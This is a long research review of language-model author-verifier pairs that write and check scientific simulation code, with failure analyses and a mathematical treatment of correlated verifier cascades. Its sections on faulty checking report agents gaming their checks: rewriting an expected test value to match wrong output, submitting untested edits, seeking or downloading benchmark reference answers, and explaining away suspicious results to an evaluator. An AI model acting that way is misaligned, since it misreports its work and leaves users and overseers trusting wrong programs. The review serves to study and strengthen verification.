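The single-response runs are a poor baseline for the pairs because Fable and Astra could not execute their code, see error messages or revise anything. In the pairs, they could do all of this and also had a verifier. Hamdi and colleagues did not run either model alone with execution and revision, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the verifier.

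Six other models all wrote more correct programs in SimpleAgent, where they could execute and revise their code, than in single responses. They gained between two and 28 correct programs in 85 runs. Kimi K3 gained nine, the same as Astra with Fable as its verifier. But Astra's failures fell by 60%, from 15 to six, while the largest reductions in SimpleAgent were smaller: 49% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and a third for Opus 5. This suggests that the pairing added something beyond execution and revision, although the comparison is between different models.

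Any benefit from the separate verifier may have come from using two models. All nine of Astra's extra successes were on tasks that Fable had solved more often than Astra in single responses. The only other task on which Astra had room to improve was the plate with no helper functions. Fable had never solved it, and Astra still succeeded three times in five with Fable as its verifier. Fable may have been good at checking the tasks it could solve. Its feedback could propose corrections, so it may also have passed on the solution, acting partly as a second author.

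### The programs that the verifiers wrongly approved

All 170 paired runs ended with the verifier's approval. The benchmark's evaluation rejected 16 of the approved programs, ten by Fable and six by Astra. A user who relied on the approval would therefore have received a wrong program 9% of the time.

This figure is not the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong programs that the verifier passes. Calculating that rate would require counting all the wrong candidates, including those the verifier sent back. The figure does expose a weakness in the design, which is that the verifier has no way to report that it cannot tell whether a program is right. A run can end only when the verifier approves a program or the pair reaches a limit on time, tokens or rounds. No pair reached a limit, so every run ended with an approval.

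Eight of the 16 wrong programs came from one task, the shape functions of the Specht element, a triangular element used to model thin plates. Shape functions determine how the program interpolates between the values at an element's corners. Each pair solved this task in only one of five runs.

Another seven wrong approvals came from the plate task with no helper functions, where the author agent has to write the same shape functions as part of a larger program. In the two plate tasks that supply the shape functions, both pairs succeeded every time. The difficulty of writing these functions therefore probably explains 15 of the 16 wrong approvals.

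Adding a verifier gave no advantage on that difficulty. Opus 5, working alone in SimpleAgent, solved five of the ten runs on these two tasks. Astra with Fable as its verifier solved four, and Fable with Astra as its verifier solved one.

On two tasks, the test-writing scores did not predict how well the models would perform as verifiers. Fable and Astra both scored 100% on the Specht task, meaning that every test they wrote accepted the correct shape functions and rejected the faulty ones, yet as verifiers they approved eight wrong versions out of ten. Conversely, Fable scored 0% on the version of the bonded-surfaces task that supplies only some of the helper functions, but Astra's successes on that version rose from three out of five to five out of five when Fable was the verifier.

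### Planted faults and real mistakes

An author agent's own mistakes come without the hints that the test-writing prompts gave, and they may also differ in kind from planted faults.

In general programming, researchers have compared the two directly. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026, not to be confused with Hamdi) had five language models write 233,300 short programs, of which 73,785 were faulty. They kept 6,066 of the faults that were hardest to expose, then selected tests written by a language model until the selection caught every planted fault that the full collection could catch.

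On average, these selections contained an input that made the faulty program behave wrongly for 32% of the real faults, but they detected only 1–2% because the expected answers in the tests were usually wrong or too weak. Hamidi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that tests which catch planted faults also tend to catch human programmers' mistakes, but their own results suggest that this does not hold for language models' mistakes. The 1–2% rate applies only to hard faults, since the study had discarded the easy ones, and to tests written by fairly small models.

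When a model writes tests for faulty code, the answers those tests expect can be wrong too. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) gave a model a faulty function from a Java library and asked for tests. The function should report that two pieces of text are equal if they contain the same characters, but it reported them as different when Java stored them as different types. The model wrote a test requiring the wrong answer. When they gave it the corrected code, it wrote a test requiring the right one.

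Zhao and colleagues collected about 100,000 tests from 11 models for 318 functions with real bugs. When the models wrote tests from correct code, the models whose tests caught more planted faults also caught more real bugs, with a correlation of 0.86. Within a single model, the relationship was weak. When the code given to the model already contained the bug, planted faults were not a useful measure, because the method keeps only tests that pass on the original program and so discards the ones that expose its bug.

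A score on planted faults may therefore help someone choose a verifier model, but it is a poor guide to whether that model will find the mistake in a particular program.

These studies also support hiding the source code from the verifier, as Hamdi and colleagues did. When Hamidi and colleagues hid the faulty program and had the model work out the expected answers from the task description, detection improved by about 6.6% on average, and in the best case rose from 1% to 28.6%. Hiding the code is only a partial protection, because a verifier that can run the program can still copy a wrong output into a test, and one that misunderstands the description will calculate a wrong answer even without seeing the code.

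### What an equal-budget comparison would need

To measure what a separate verifier contributes, researchers would have to compare the author-verifier pair with a single agent that has everything else the pair has. The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) recommends comparing a system with several roles against one agent that has all the context, against repeated attempts followed by selection, and against fixed automatic checks, all at the same budget.

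For the finite element tasks, Astra would work alone in one set-up, where it could run code, would keep a permanent collection of tests and could submit only when every test passed. Another set-up would use Astra as both author agent and verifier, in separate conversations. Comparing these two would measure the effect of separation, and comparing the Astra–Astra pair with the Astra–Fable pair would measure the effect of a second model. A further set-up could spend the same money on several independent attempts by Astra and choose the program whose outputs agree with most of the others.

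A fair comparison between a pair and a single agent requires equal actual spending. Hamdi and colleagues gave each pair the same limit as SimpleAgent, two million tokens per run, but a limit that no run reaches does not make spending equal. Astra with Fable as its verifier cost $65.72 for 85 runs, and Opus 5 alone in SimpleAgent cost $38.54. Astra and Fable cost about twice as much per token as Opus 5, so the pair may have used no more tokens than the single agent, though discounts for repeated input make this a rough estimate.

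The comparison would also need many more runs. If Astra alone removed a third of its failures, as Opus 5 did, it would fail 10 of 85 runs, compared with six when it had a verifier. Researchers would need about 600 runs per set-up to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, assuming the runs are independent. At the pair's average of $0.77 per run, each set-up would cost about $460. Adding tasks would be as valuable as adding runs, because one kind of shape function accounts for nearly all of the pairs' failures.

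Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for scientific code. Neither PhysVEC's five-task result nor AutoMOOSE's ablation includes one, and Hamdi and colleagues list it as future work.

### The closest comparisons in general coding

The nearest equivalent is *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). It tested 17 ways to organise checking, using seven coding models and about 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) and SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software projects). In some set-ups, the agent had to recheck its own work before finishing. In others, a separate critic started with a fresh context, examined the work and ran its own checks. The critic could not edit anything, so the agent made any repairs.

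The table shows the average change in percentage points and the cost relative to an agent with no added checking. The costs in the second row are ranges for several similar designs.

| Set-up | Terminal-Bench | Cost | SWE-bench Verified | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent must recheck its work, with time reserved | +4.8 | 1.13× | +4.1 | 1.20× |
| Agent's work rejected automatically, with time reserved | +6.0 | 1.60–1.76× | +6.2 | 1.48–1.56× |
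| Separate critic, four designs | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13–1.25× | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.04× |

The separate critic did better than self-checks on Terminal-Bench at similar cost, and about as well on SWE-bench Verified at lower cost. In one case, Qwen3.7-Max was rewriting a COBOL program in Python, and its own checks of valid and invalid transactions passed. The critic tried a subtraction that went below zero. The Python version wrote a minus sign that the original would have left out, which broke the record's format. The agent then fixed the error.

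This does not settle the question, for two reasons. The critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, which was not one of the seven coding models, so its advantage may again come from using a second model. It was also cheaper per token than six of the seven, so the same money bought more checking. The results also varied widely between coding models, which the averages don't show. On SWE-bench Verified, the four critic designs raised Kimi K2.7 Code's score by 14 to 21 points but changed Qwen3.7-Max's by −1 to +5 points.

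Extra checking does not always help. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), MiniMax-M2.7 solved 75.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks without verification and 75.3% when it verified each of its own steps, at more than three times the cost. A separate reviewer does not always help either. *Adversarial Review* (2026) reports a 77% pass rate with one reviewer on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, and 75% with two independent reviewers. Both rates were within noise of the rates for self-revision and for no review.

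Other equal-budget studies divide the work differently, so they provide only indirect evidence about verification. *CodeTeam* (2026), which has several agents plan, write and verify whole software projects, passed 48.3% of the tests it counted, compared with 45.8% for a single agent with the same computing time. Neither completed any project. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), a single agent matched or beat teams of agents working in parallel at most budgets. *TasteVal* (2026) gave one research agent the same computing budget as a researcher and a coder working separately, and found no clear difference in the results.

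In *At Equal Inference Cost*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of planner, executor and critic, giving each the same number of model calls for improving its prompts. The team then completed 76.9% of a set of simulated household tasks and the single agent 75.4%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The team also used 1.8 times as many calls per task. All the roles ran on one small model, and the critic never changed the executor's decision.

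These results may disagree partly because the critics had different abilities. The critic in the study by Zhang and colleagues could run the program and return a failing case, whereas the reviewers in *Adversarial Review* commented on the code and the author agent edited it once. AgentCoder is consistent with this explanation, since most of its gain came from running the tests.

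## Why do wrong simulations pass their checks?

Before pairing an author agent with a verifier, Hamdi and colleagues studied agents that checked their own work. Six models attempted the 17 finite element tasks in SimpleAgent and again in OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent with a command line, permanent files and internet access. They submitted 926 programs, of which 249 (27%) were wrong. The agents had tested all of these wrong programs in some way.

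### Classifying the 249 failures

Hamdi and colleagues defined six kinds of faulty checking, based on their own reading of more than 20 of the failed runs and on trial classifications by language models. Three models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) then classified all 249 runs independently. Each model received the task, a record of what the agent did, the submitted program, the reference program and the benchmark's evaluation results. A model could give one run several labels.

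The three judges chose identical sets of labels for 104 runs. For the other 145, GPT-6 Astra read the evidence and the judges' reasons and made the final decision. It did not have to follow the majority, and it could add a label that no judge had chosen.

| Fault in the checking | Wrong submissions | Effect of a separate verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Tests left out relevant cases | 182 (73.1%) | Reduces it |
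| Agent relied on general properties | 175 (70.3%) | Changes little |
| Code and test shared an assumption | 71 (28.5%) | Reduces it if the verifier reads the task differently |
| Agent changed the test to fit the result | 30 (12.0%) | Stops the author, but the verifier can still do it |
| Agent changed the code after testing | 15 (6.0%) | Removes it if only the tested version can be submitted |
| Assertions were too loose to fail | 11 (4.4%) | Changes little |

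The last column is an inference from how the author-verifier pairs work, because Hamdi and colleagues did not classify the pairs' own failures. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a run can have more than one label. For example, 137 runs had both of the two most common faults.

These are shares of failures, so they don't show how often a fault leads to failure. Nobody classified the 677 correct submissions. If three quarters of those also had narrow tests, narrow testing would not distinguish the failures from the successes. The judges also knew which inputs had exposed the error, which made it easy to say which test was missing.

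The labels are also uncertain. Agreement among the three judges was 0.88 for changes after testing, 0.61 for missing cases and 0.55 for loose assertions, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The final share for each of the six faults is also higher than the judges' average, such as 28.5% compared with 23.4% for shared assumptions. The totals therefore depend partly on how readily Astra applied a label.

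### Tests that are too narrow or too general

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program to simulate the vibration of a three-dimensional solid and tested it only on a cube aligned with the coordinate axes. The program passed those tests but failed the benchmark's case with a distorted mesh.

Such a cube is an easy test. A finite element program calculates on an idealised element and uses a matrix, the Jacobian, to convert derivatives to the shape of the real one. For an aligned cube, the Jacobian is the same at every point, with equal numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so a program that transposes it by mistake or evaluates it at only one point still gets the right answer. On a distorted element, either mistake changes the result.

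The program mentioned earlier that failed on a distorted mesh was GLM-5.2's attempt at the same task. GLM-5.2 had checked that the matrix was symmetric, that rigid-body motion produced no stress, and that the Jacobian's determinant was right for a unit cube. It took these results as confirmation that the formulation was correct, but many wrong programs pass the same checks. For example, if a bug doubled the material's stiffness, the matrix would still be symmetric and rigid-body motion would still produce no stress.

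*ScienceIDE* (2026), which tests agents on existing scientific codebases, reports similar failures. Of 358 attempts, 125 failed. On one task, correct and faulty repairs both passed a check that compared repeated runs of the repaired code, which shows only that the program gives the same answer each time. On a task involving the astrophysics code PLUTO, GPT-6 Astra changed one routine and accepted the fix after testing that routine, but the real defect remained in the handoff between substeps.

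A separate verifier can improve test coverage because it chooses cases from the task description and has not just written the code. For example, Astra tried other loads and meshes on Fable's program for rubber-like solids. But a separate verifier might still not try a distorted mesh, so a written requirement to do so would be more dependable.

Separating the author from the verifier does less to reduce the reliance on general properties, because the verifier usually has no known answer either and a symmetry is just as convenient for it to test. These properties are still worth testing, and one of them, the boundary shift, exposed Fable's wrong derivative. But it is a mistake to accept a program on this evidence alone, without comparing any numbers with an exact solution.

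### The same mistake in the code and the test

In a task about stretching a metal bar beyond its elastic limit, Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter. It then used the same interpretation to calculate the expected stresses for its tests. The tests passed, but the program failed four of the benchmark's five checks.

An invented example shows why such tests are useless. Suppose the metal has an elastic stiffness of 200 gigapascals (GPa) and a hardening modulus of 20 GPa. The hardening modulus relates stress to the permanent part of the strain, so beyond the elastic limit the stress rises by 200 × 20/220 = 18.2 GPa per unit of total strain. An agent that mistakenly uses 20 GPa per unit of total strain will calculate stresses that rise 10% too fast. If it uses the same slope to calculate the expected stresses, the calculated and expected values will agree to the last digit, and tightening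 the tolerance will not expose the mistake.

A separate verifier has not committed to the author's interpretation, but it can still misread the same sentence. Better models do not clearly avoid this problem. Seven of Claude Opus 5's 19 failures were labelled as misreadings, compared with 11 of 68 for GPT-5.6 Luna, the weaker programmer. Opus 5 had so few failures that the difference between the two shares is uncertain.

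### Changing the test, or the code after the test

On another stretched-bar task, Kimi K3 started with a correct expected stress, but its program gave a different value. Kimi K3 then replaced the expected stress with a calculation that reproduced the program's output, and left the program unchanged. The program passed the revised tests but failed three of five checks.

Agents should be allowed to change their tests, because the tests are often wrong. When Fable wrote tests without being able to run them, only about half met the benchmark's two requirements. An agent that finds a discrepancy has to work out whether the code or the test is wrong, but the easiest way to remove the discrepancy is to edit the test.

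A separate verifier takes this option away from the author agent. But in Hamdi and colleagues' pairs, the verifier can rewrite or delete its own tests, so it too can let a wrong program pass. A record of every deleted test, with the reason, would at least let a person see when this had happened. An expected value from outside the agents, such as the −2 in PhysVEC's two-site assertion, is safer still if neither agent can edit it.

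Changes after testing are easier to prevent. GPT-5.6 Luna passed its tests on one stretched-bar task, revised the formula for plastic strain and submitted the new version without running it. The program then returned a negative accumulated plastic strain, which is impossible because this quantity can only grow. Of the 15 cases of this kind, 14 came from SimpleAgent, which checks only that the latest run ended without an error.

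The pairs' approval rule closes this gap, but SimpleAgent could get the same protection without a second agent by submitting the exact file that passed the tests.

Adding agents can bring the problem back. In *SciMARS* (2026), a team of agents had to count cells in microscope images and save ten predictions. The author agent produced ten varied predictions, and the verifier approved them. A third agent, assigned to finalise the work, then rewrote how the program searched for its files. The program read the wrong folder and overwrote the predictions with ten zeros. A later version of the system passed the code and the verification evidence to the finalising agent, which left the predictions unchanged.

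### Assertions that cannot fail

The rarest label applied to tests like the one mentioned earlier, in which Luna allowed an error larger than the displacement. A separate verifier can choose an equally bad tolerance, but running its tests on a program with a deliberately added bug would expose the mistake.

### Errors that survive a build-and-run check

Discrete-event simulations, like finite element programs, can have silent errors. They follow a system from one event to the next, such as a part arriving at a machine or a machine breaking down. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 build factory models from written descriptions, and accepted a model if its results matched a reference model's within set margins, such as 5% for throughput.

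The agents built valid models in 207 of 243 attempts. Six attempts ran out of tokens. In the other 30, the model ran without trouble but gave wrong answers.

| Error | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Counted an operator's break as working time | 15 |
| Doubled a demand that the starting model had already doubled | 9 |
| Used the wrong time unit | 3 |
| Added a priority rule that the task did not contain | 2 |
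| Misrepresented how a forklift handles goods | 1 |

In the most common error, the agent stopped two workstations for the operator's break but left the operator on duty. The operator stayed assigned to a half-finished part during the break, so the simulation showed the operator as busy 94% of the time instead of the correct 88%. The throughput and queue lengths were right, so a test of those outputs alone would have passed.

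Most of the attempts had to pass an automatic gate, which built the model and ran it briefly to look for errors and deadlocks. The gate rejected none of the wrong models. To find out why, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira planted 45 defects in correct models. The gate caught four of them, all missing connections that halted a production line, whereas a factory model with a wrong capacity or time unit still runs.

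They then wrote eight checks on the models' behaviour. One tested Little's law, which states that the average number of parts in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time they spend there. If ten parts arrive per hour and each stays for half an hour, the system should contain five parts on average. Another looked for operators who were busy at a stopped station.

The eight checks flagged 16 of the 30 wrong models. That result is less impressive because the operator check flagged 15 of them, and the people who wrote it already knew about the error it caught. The sixteenth model had the wrong time unit but was flagged for an unrelated reason. None of the checks detected the doubled demand or the added rule. Those models describe a factory that works consistently but is not the one requested.

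A verifier could catch such errors by comparing the simulation model with the request, if it interprets the request correctly. In the doubled-demand task, the request said that demand "has doubled", and the starting model already included the increase. All nine attempts, by both Claude models, doubled it again. A verifier using either Claude model might well have misread the request the same way. A person might have asked what the sentence meant, but the agents asked no questions in any attempt.

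More precise requests could prevent some of these errors. When Opus 5.5 wrote six of the models in Python instead, all 18 attempts were valid, compared with 15 of 18 in the researchers' own simulator. All three failures were the operator error, which the Python instructions almost ruled out by defining "busy" as working on a part.

### When the reference is wrong

Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira also gave Opus 5.5 the much larger job of rebuilding a published model of a welding workshop. The agent's own checks found two to five real faults in each of the six versions built in the simulator. The finished versions still differed from one another by about 5%, and nothing inside them revealed the disagreement.

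Three further versions, written in Python, agreed closely with one another but needed about 6% more time per product than the published model. The researchers traced the gap to an error in the published model, where one operation occupied the wrong overhead crane. After they fixed this error and revised the specification, nine new agent-built versions agreed with the corrected model to within 0.4%.

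Before the correction, some of the simulator versions closest to the published result came from agents that had simplified the rules. These simplifications had moved their answers towards a wrong reference. A verifier that treated the published number as the truth would have rated these versions above the Python versions that followed the specification literally.

### False alarms and harmful repairs

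The eight behavioural checks also flagged 21 of the 207 valid factory models, a false alarm rate of 10%. Valid models far outnumbered wrong ones, so more than half of the 37 flagged models were valid. Most of the false alarms came from the Little's law check on a task where a long queue built up. The law holds for averages over a long period, and the test runs were too short for it to apply.

A false alarm does little harm if somebody investigates it and leaves the code alone, but in a repair loop the author agent is under pressure to change something. Hamdi and colleagues' pairs can finish only when every test passes, so if a test is mistaken, either the verifier must correct it or the author agent must make the program wrong. The author agent can't easily argue that the test is at fault because it cannot see the test's code. In the Gray–Scott scenario described earlier, an author agent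 that obeyed the validator would have had to change a correct simulation so that it conserved energy.

Asking the verifier to explain its verdict and propose fixes may make it reject more correct programs. *SIRIS* (2026), a study of whether language models can tell when a simulator's limitations matter, cites Jin and Chen's finding that such prompts can have this effect in code review. But an author agent needs explanations and fixes when its program is wrong.

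The cause named in the feedback also matters. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) tested this outside simulation, with an agent that answered questions about customer orders by running code. The researchers planted a bug and limited the repair to the part of the agent that contained it. The edits repaired 90% of the answers the bug had spoiled when the feedback described relevant failures, but only 26% when it described failures on a different kind of question. The edits also broke about 5% of the answers that had been correct.

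Simulation systems can give misleading feedback too. Manna and colleagues pair each of AutoMOOSE's physics tests with a likely cause of failure, but one symptom can have several causes. If the number of grains fits the growth law poorly, the run may have been too short, or the simulated piece of metal may have contained too few grains. A longer run can fix the first problem but makes the second worse, because grains continue to disappear.

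*Self-Refining Topology Optimization via an LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) reports a bad repair in topology optimisation, which computes where a structure needs material. A reviewer agent reads error messages and advises the agent that writes the code. In one run, its advice introduced a new error without fixing the original one, but the agents recovered in later rounds. This recovery is less reassuring for physics, because the reviewer relies on runtime errors, and a repair that reversed the sign of a force would not produce one.

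No simulation study appears to have measured how often a false alarm leads an author agent to break correct code. Researchers could measure this by starting the loop with correct programs and counting how many are still correct at the end.

The nearest evidence concerns agents that revise their own work. Hamdi and colleagues compared SimpleAgent with single responses on 102 combinations of model and task. SimpleAgent succeeded more often on 41 and less often on 12. OpenHands succeeded more often on 31 and less often on 18. With five trials per combination, chance could explain many of the small declines, but probably not the largest. On one version of the three-dimensional vibration task, GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in all five single responses but in none of its five OpenHands runs, although it submitted a completed program every time. The prompts and tools also differed, so the revisions may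 not have caused the drop.

### Satisfying the check without solving the problem

*El Agente Forjador* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose agents write their own tools for quantum chemistry and quantum dynamics. After an agent finishes a task, an evaluator agent in a fresh session reads the report and decides whether more work is needed. The evaluator answers yes-or-no questions about bugs, missing computations and missing results, but none directly about whether the physics is right.

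Zhang, Yin and colleagues warn that the evaluator may miss subtle errors, and that agents may come to exploit its weaknesses. During a run, an author agent's context fills with information about what the evaluator accepts, even though its underlying model does not change. The agent can use that information to improve the simulation or to improve only the report.

The paper's example of a plausible wrong answer is a molecule that settles at a saddle point. A program searches for a molecule's stable shape by moving the atoms until the forces on them vanish. The forces also vanish at a saddle point, where the energy is lowest in some directions but highest in another. Ammonia's stable shape, for example, is a pyramid, but if the search starts with all four atoms in a plane, symmetry can keep them there. The program reports convergence, and the energy looks reasonable.

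Calculating the vibrational frequencies exposes the error, because a saddle point has an imaginary frequency, unlike a stable shape. The instructions for some of the benchmark's chemistry tasks require this check. An evaluator that checked only whether the optimisation had finished would accept flat ammonia.

Zhang and colleagues present exploitation as a limitation and did not measure how often it occurs, but their results show that approval is a weak guarantee. Five coding agents working with only the evaluator, without the tool-writing stages, averaged 76.7% on the chemistry tasks and 91.3% on the dynamics tasks. Accuracy and method each counted for half of the score. The lost marks include partial credit and any tasks that the evaluator never approved, so they are not a false acceptance rate.

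An agent can also explain away a suspicious result instead of editing a test. In one case study, El Agente Forjador estimated the first excitation energy of ethylene with a quantum algorithm. A small calculation gave 4.88 electronvolts (eV), close to the 4.29 eV from a conventional method, but a larger one gave 2.29 eV. In its report, the agent attributed the low value to the larger set of excitations and to the coarse set of functions for representing the electrons. That may be correct. The conventional calculation had used a finer set of functions, so repeating it with the coarse set would have tested the explanation.

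Zhang and colleagues suggest checks based on conservation laws, symmetries and known limits, which should be harder to exploit than general questions about completeness. This remedy may have limits, because relying on such properties was one of the two most common faults in the finite element failures. A known limit with an exact number is stronger evidence than a symmetry, since fewer wrong programs will reproduce it.

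Agents sometimes look for existing answers instead of solving the task. In preliminary runs of OpenHands, some tried to find the benchmark's reference programs on the computer. Hamdi and colleagues then isolated the agents from those files, but the agents still had internet access, and some downloaded material from the public repository of the older FEM-Bench tasks. Zhang and colleagues told their evaluator to inspect the author agent's files to prevent cheating, and confirmed afterwards that no run had copied a reference answer.

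Hiding the tests makes them harder to exploit but gives the author agent less to work with. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* measured how much an agent can do with almost no information.

### Running out of rounds

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of general coding, agents that submitted wrong work were told only that verification had failed. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 fixed their errors in about 30% of cases after one such message and one repair attempt. Allowing up to eight rounds raised this to between 54% and 59%, but no round after the fourth added more than three percentage points. The study concludes that extra attempts are an inefficient substitute for telling the agent what is wrong.

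Every loop therefore needs a limit and a rule for tasks that reach it. El Agente Forjador marks a task as failed if the evaluator still hasn't accepted the result after five rounds, so nobody mistakes that result for a verified one.

A limit on tokens or time can also leave the user without a correct program. In Hamdi and colleagues' study, nine of 510 SimpleAgent runs and 83 of 510 OpenHands runs reached such a limit. Kimi K3 solved one version of the bonded-surfaces task in all five single responses, but in OpenHands it used up two million tokens in each of its five runs and submitted nothing.

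## Why does adding verifiers stop helping when they share errors?

Repeating a check can catch errors that a verifier missed the first time. *VeriMath* (2026), a system that writes mathematics exam questions, accepts a question only after its verifier passes it three times in a row. Such repetition helps less if each check tends to miss the same errors as the one before.

### The chance that an accepted simulation is wrong

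How far to trust a verifier's approval depends on three rates: the fraction e of the author's simulations that are wrong, the fraction m of those wrong simulations that the verifier accepts, and the fraction f of correct simulations that it rejects.

Suppose e = 0.2, m = 0.1 and f = 0.05. These rates are invented, and every figure worked out from them, here and below, is arithmetic and not a measurement. Of 1,000 simulations, 200 are wrong and 800 are correct. The verifier passes 20 of the wrong ones and 760 of the correct ones. So 20 of the 780 accepted simulations are wrong, or 2.6%. In general,

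P(wrong | accepted) = em / (em + (1 − e)(1 − f))

Before the check, the odds that a simulation is correct are 800 to 200, or 4 to 1. Afterwards, the odds for an accepted simulation are 760 to 20, or 38 to 1, so the verifier has multiplied them by (1 − f)/m, which is 9.5. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, proves that each further verifier multiplies the odds again if the verifiers' mistakes are independent, meaning that when the first verifier misses an error, the second is no more likely to miss it. A second verifier with the same rates would then raise the odds to 361 to 1, leaving 0.28% of the accepted simulations wrong.

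### Errors that every verifier misses

Now suppose no verifier can detect a fraction b of the author's errors, perhaps because the author and all the verifiers misread the same sentence of an article. With b = 0.3, every verifier misses 60 of the 200 wrong simulations. One verifier passes those 60 plus 10% of the other 140, or 74 in total. It still passes 760 correct simulations, so 74 of the 834 accepted ones are wrong, or 8.9%.

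Suppose ten verifiers must all accept a simulation, and the user discards anything that one of them rejects. Almost no visible errors get through, but all 60 invisible ones do. Each verifier also rejects 5% of the correct simulations that reach it, so only 800 × 0.95¹⁰, or 479, of those are accepted. This means 60 of the 539 accepted simulations are wrong, or 11.1%. For k verifiers, the earlier formula holds with b + (1 − b)mᵏ in place of m and (1 − f)ᵏ in place of 1 − f.

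The table also includes verifiers with no invisible errors. Each passes 37% of wrong simulations, independently of the others. This is the same overall rate as in the example (30% invisible plus a tenth of the other 70%).

| Verifiers that must all accept | Independent misses | 30% invisible | 30% invisible, no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 8.5% |
| 2 | 3.7% | 7.8% | 7.1% |
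| 3 | 1.5% | 8.1% | 7.0% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 8.8% | 7.0% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 11.1% | 7.0% |

The first two columns match for a single verifier and differ only when there are two or more, so measuring one verifier's false acceptance rate cannot show which column applies.

In the middle column, the third verifier already does harm. It rejects about 36 correct simulations and catches only one wrong one, because the first two have removed nearly all the errors it could have caught. These figures assume that false alarms occur at random. If all the verifiers rejected the same 40 correct simulations, the later ones would remove no more correct simulations, and the error rate would level off at 7.3%.

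*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes a real data-processing error that two separate calculations did not reveal. A program compared two public satellite catalogues and counted the objects that only one of them listed as still in orbit. One piece of code calculated the count in Python from the source files, and another used database queries. Both returned 932, but Rovai's later reference count is 220. Both had imported the same list of status codes, which was based on a misreading of the catalogue's vocabulary. For example, the list treated a spacecraft whose record ended with a docking as still in orbit, even if the craft had later landed. Any additional code that imported the list would also have returned 932.

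Approval rates cannot show how large b is, because a wrong simulation that every verifier accepts looks the same as a correct one. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measured how many errors a verifier missed on school mathematics problems. A second model checked a small model's answers without seeing the solutions, and the researchers retrained the small model on corrections of the rejected answers. The error rate estimated through the verifier stayed near 3%, while the true rate was between 14% and 32%. This was a single training run with older models, but the gap is too large to be an accident of that run.

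### When verifiers share some of their misses

The example divides errors into those that no verifier can detect and those that every verifier has the same chance of catching. Real errors probably lie between these extremes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, July 2026), a theoretical note, models this for a cascade, a series of verifiers that must all accept.

Han gives each of the author's errors its own chance a of passing any given verifier. A wrong array index might have a = 0.1 and a misread parameter a = 0.9. For any one error, the verifiers' verdicts are independent. They are correlated overall only because a varies from one error to another. In the simplest version, the verifiers never flag correct work.

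Suppose that a, the probability that a verifier passes an error, is 0.1 for half of 100 errors and 0.9 for the other half. The first verifier passes 5 of the first kind and 45 of the second, so it catches half of the errors. Most of the remaining errors are ones that verifiers usually miss, so the second verifier passes 41 of the 50 and catches only 18%. The third catches 11% of those 41. If the verifiers were independent and each caught half of the errors it received, 25 would remain after the second check and 12 or 13 after the third.

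This selection of survivors is why reliability grows more slowly than Aksu's law predicts. The error rate after k verifiers is

eMₖ / (eMₖ + 1 − e)

where Mₖ is the average of aᵏ over the author's errors. If every error had the same a, Mₖ would be aᵏ and would shrink by a constant factor with each verifier. If a varies at all, the factor by which the odds improve gets smaller each time. The first verifier is as useful as under independence, and the overestimate begins with the second. In Han's words, correlation "does not tax the first gate; it taxes the extrapolation".

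How quickly the benefit fades depends on the errors with *a* close to 1. If errors become smoothly rarer as *a* approaches 1, and none has *a* = 1, the error rate eventually falls like a power of *k*, such as 1/*k*², instead of exponentially. In Han's main example, half of the answers are initially wrong and a verifier passes 30% of errors on average. The correlation between two verdicts on the same error is 0.3, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical.

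| Verifiers | Error rate under independence | Error rate with correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

Here extra verifiers always help a little, and reliability has no ceiling. A ceiling appears if some fraction b of the errors has a = 1, because Mₖ can then never fall below b. Verifiers can then improve the odds by a factor of at most 1/b, however many there are. In the earlier example, 1/b is 3.33, so odds of 4 to 1 can rise to at most 13.3 to 1, which corresponds to the 7.0% in the last column of the first table.

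Han then adds false alarms, letting the chance of acceptance vary among correct answers too. Each added verifier now filters out both wrong and correct answers, and the long-run outcome depends on which disappear faster. If errors that almost always pass are more common than correct answers that do, further verifiers eventually do harm. In one of Han's examples, a verifier accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. The error rate falls from 31% after one verifier to 21% after five, then rises to 38% after twenty.

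### What is proved and what is fitted

The slowing growth, the power law, the ceiling and the eventual harm are theorems, so they hold for any author and verifiers that meet the assumptions. The main assumption is that a single number describes how deceptive an error is to every verifier. This assumption fits repeated runs of one model, or models with the same blind spots, better than a mixture of different checks.

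Han's paper fits the model only to synthetic data. Han generated verdicts on 4,000 imaginary cases with a correlation of 0.3, estimated the model from eight verdicts per case, and predicted the reliability of longer cascades. For five verifiers, the prediction was 95.4% and the true value was 95.3%, whereas assuming independence gave 99.8%. This shows that the estimation method works when the model is true, but not that language models behave this way. Han describes measurements on real authors and verifiers as still in progress.

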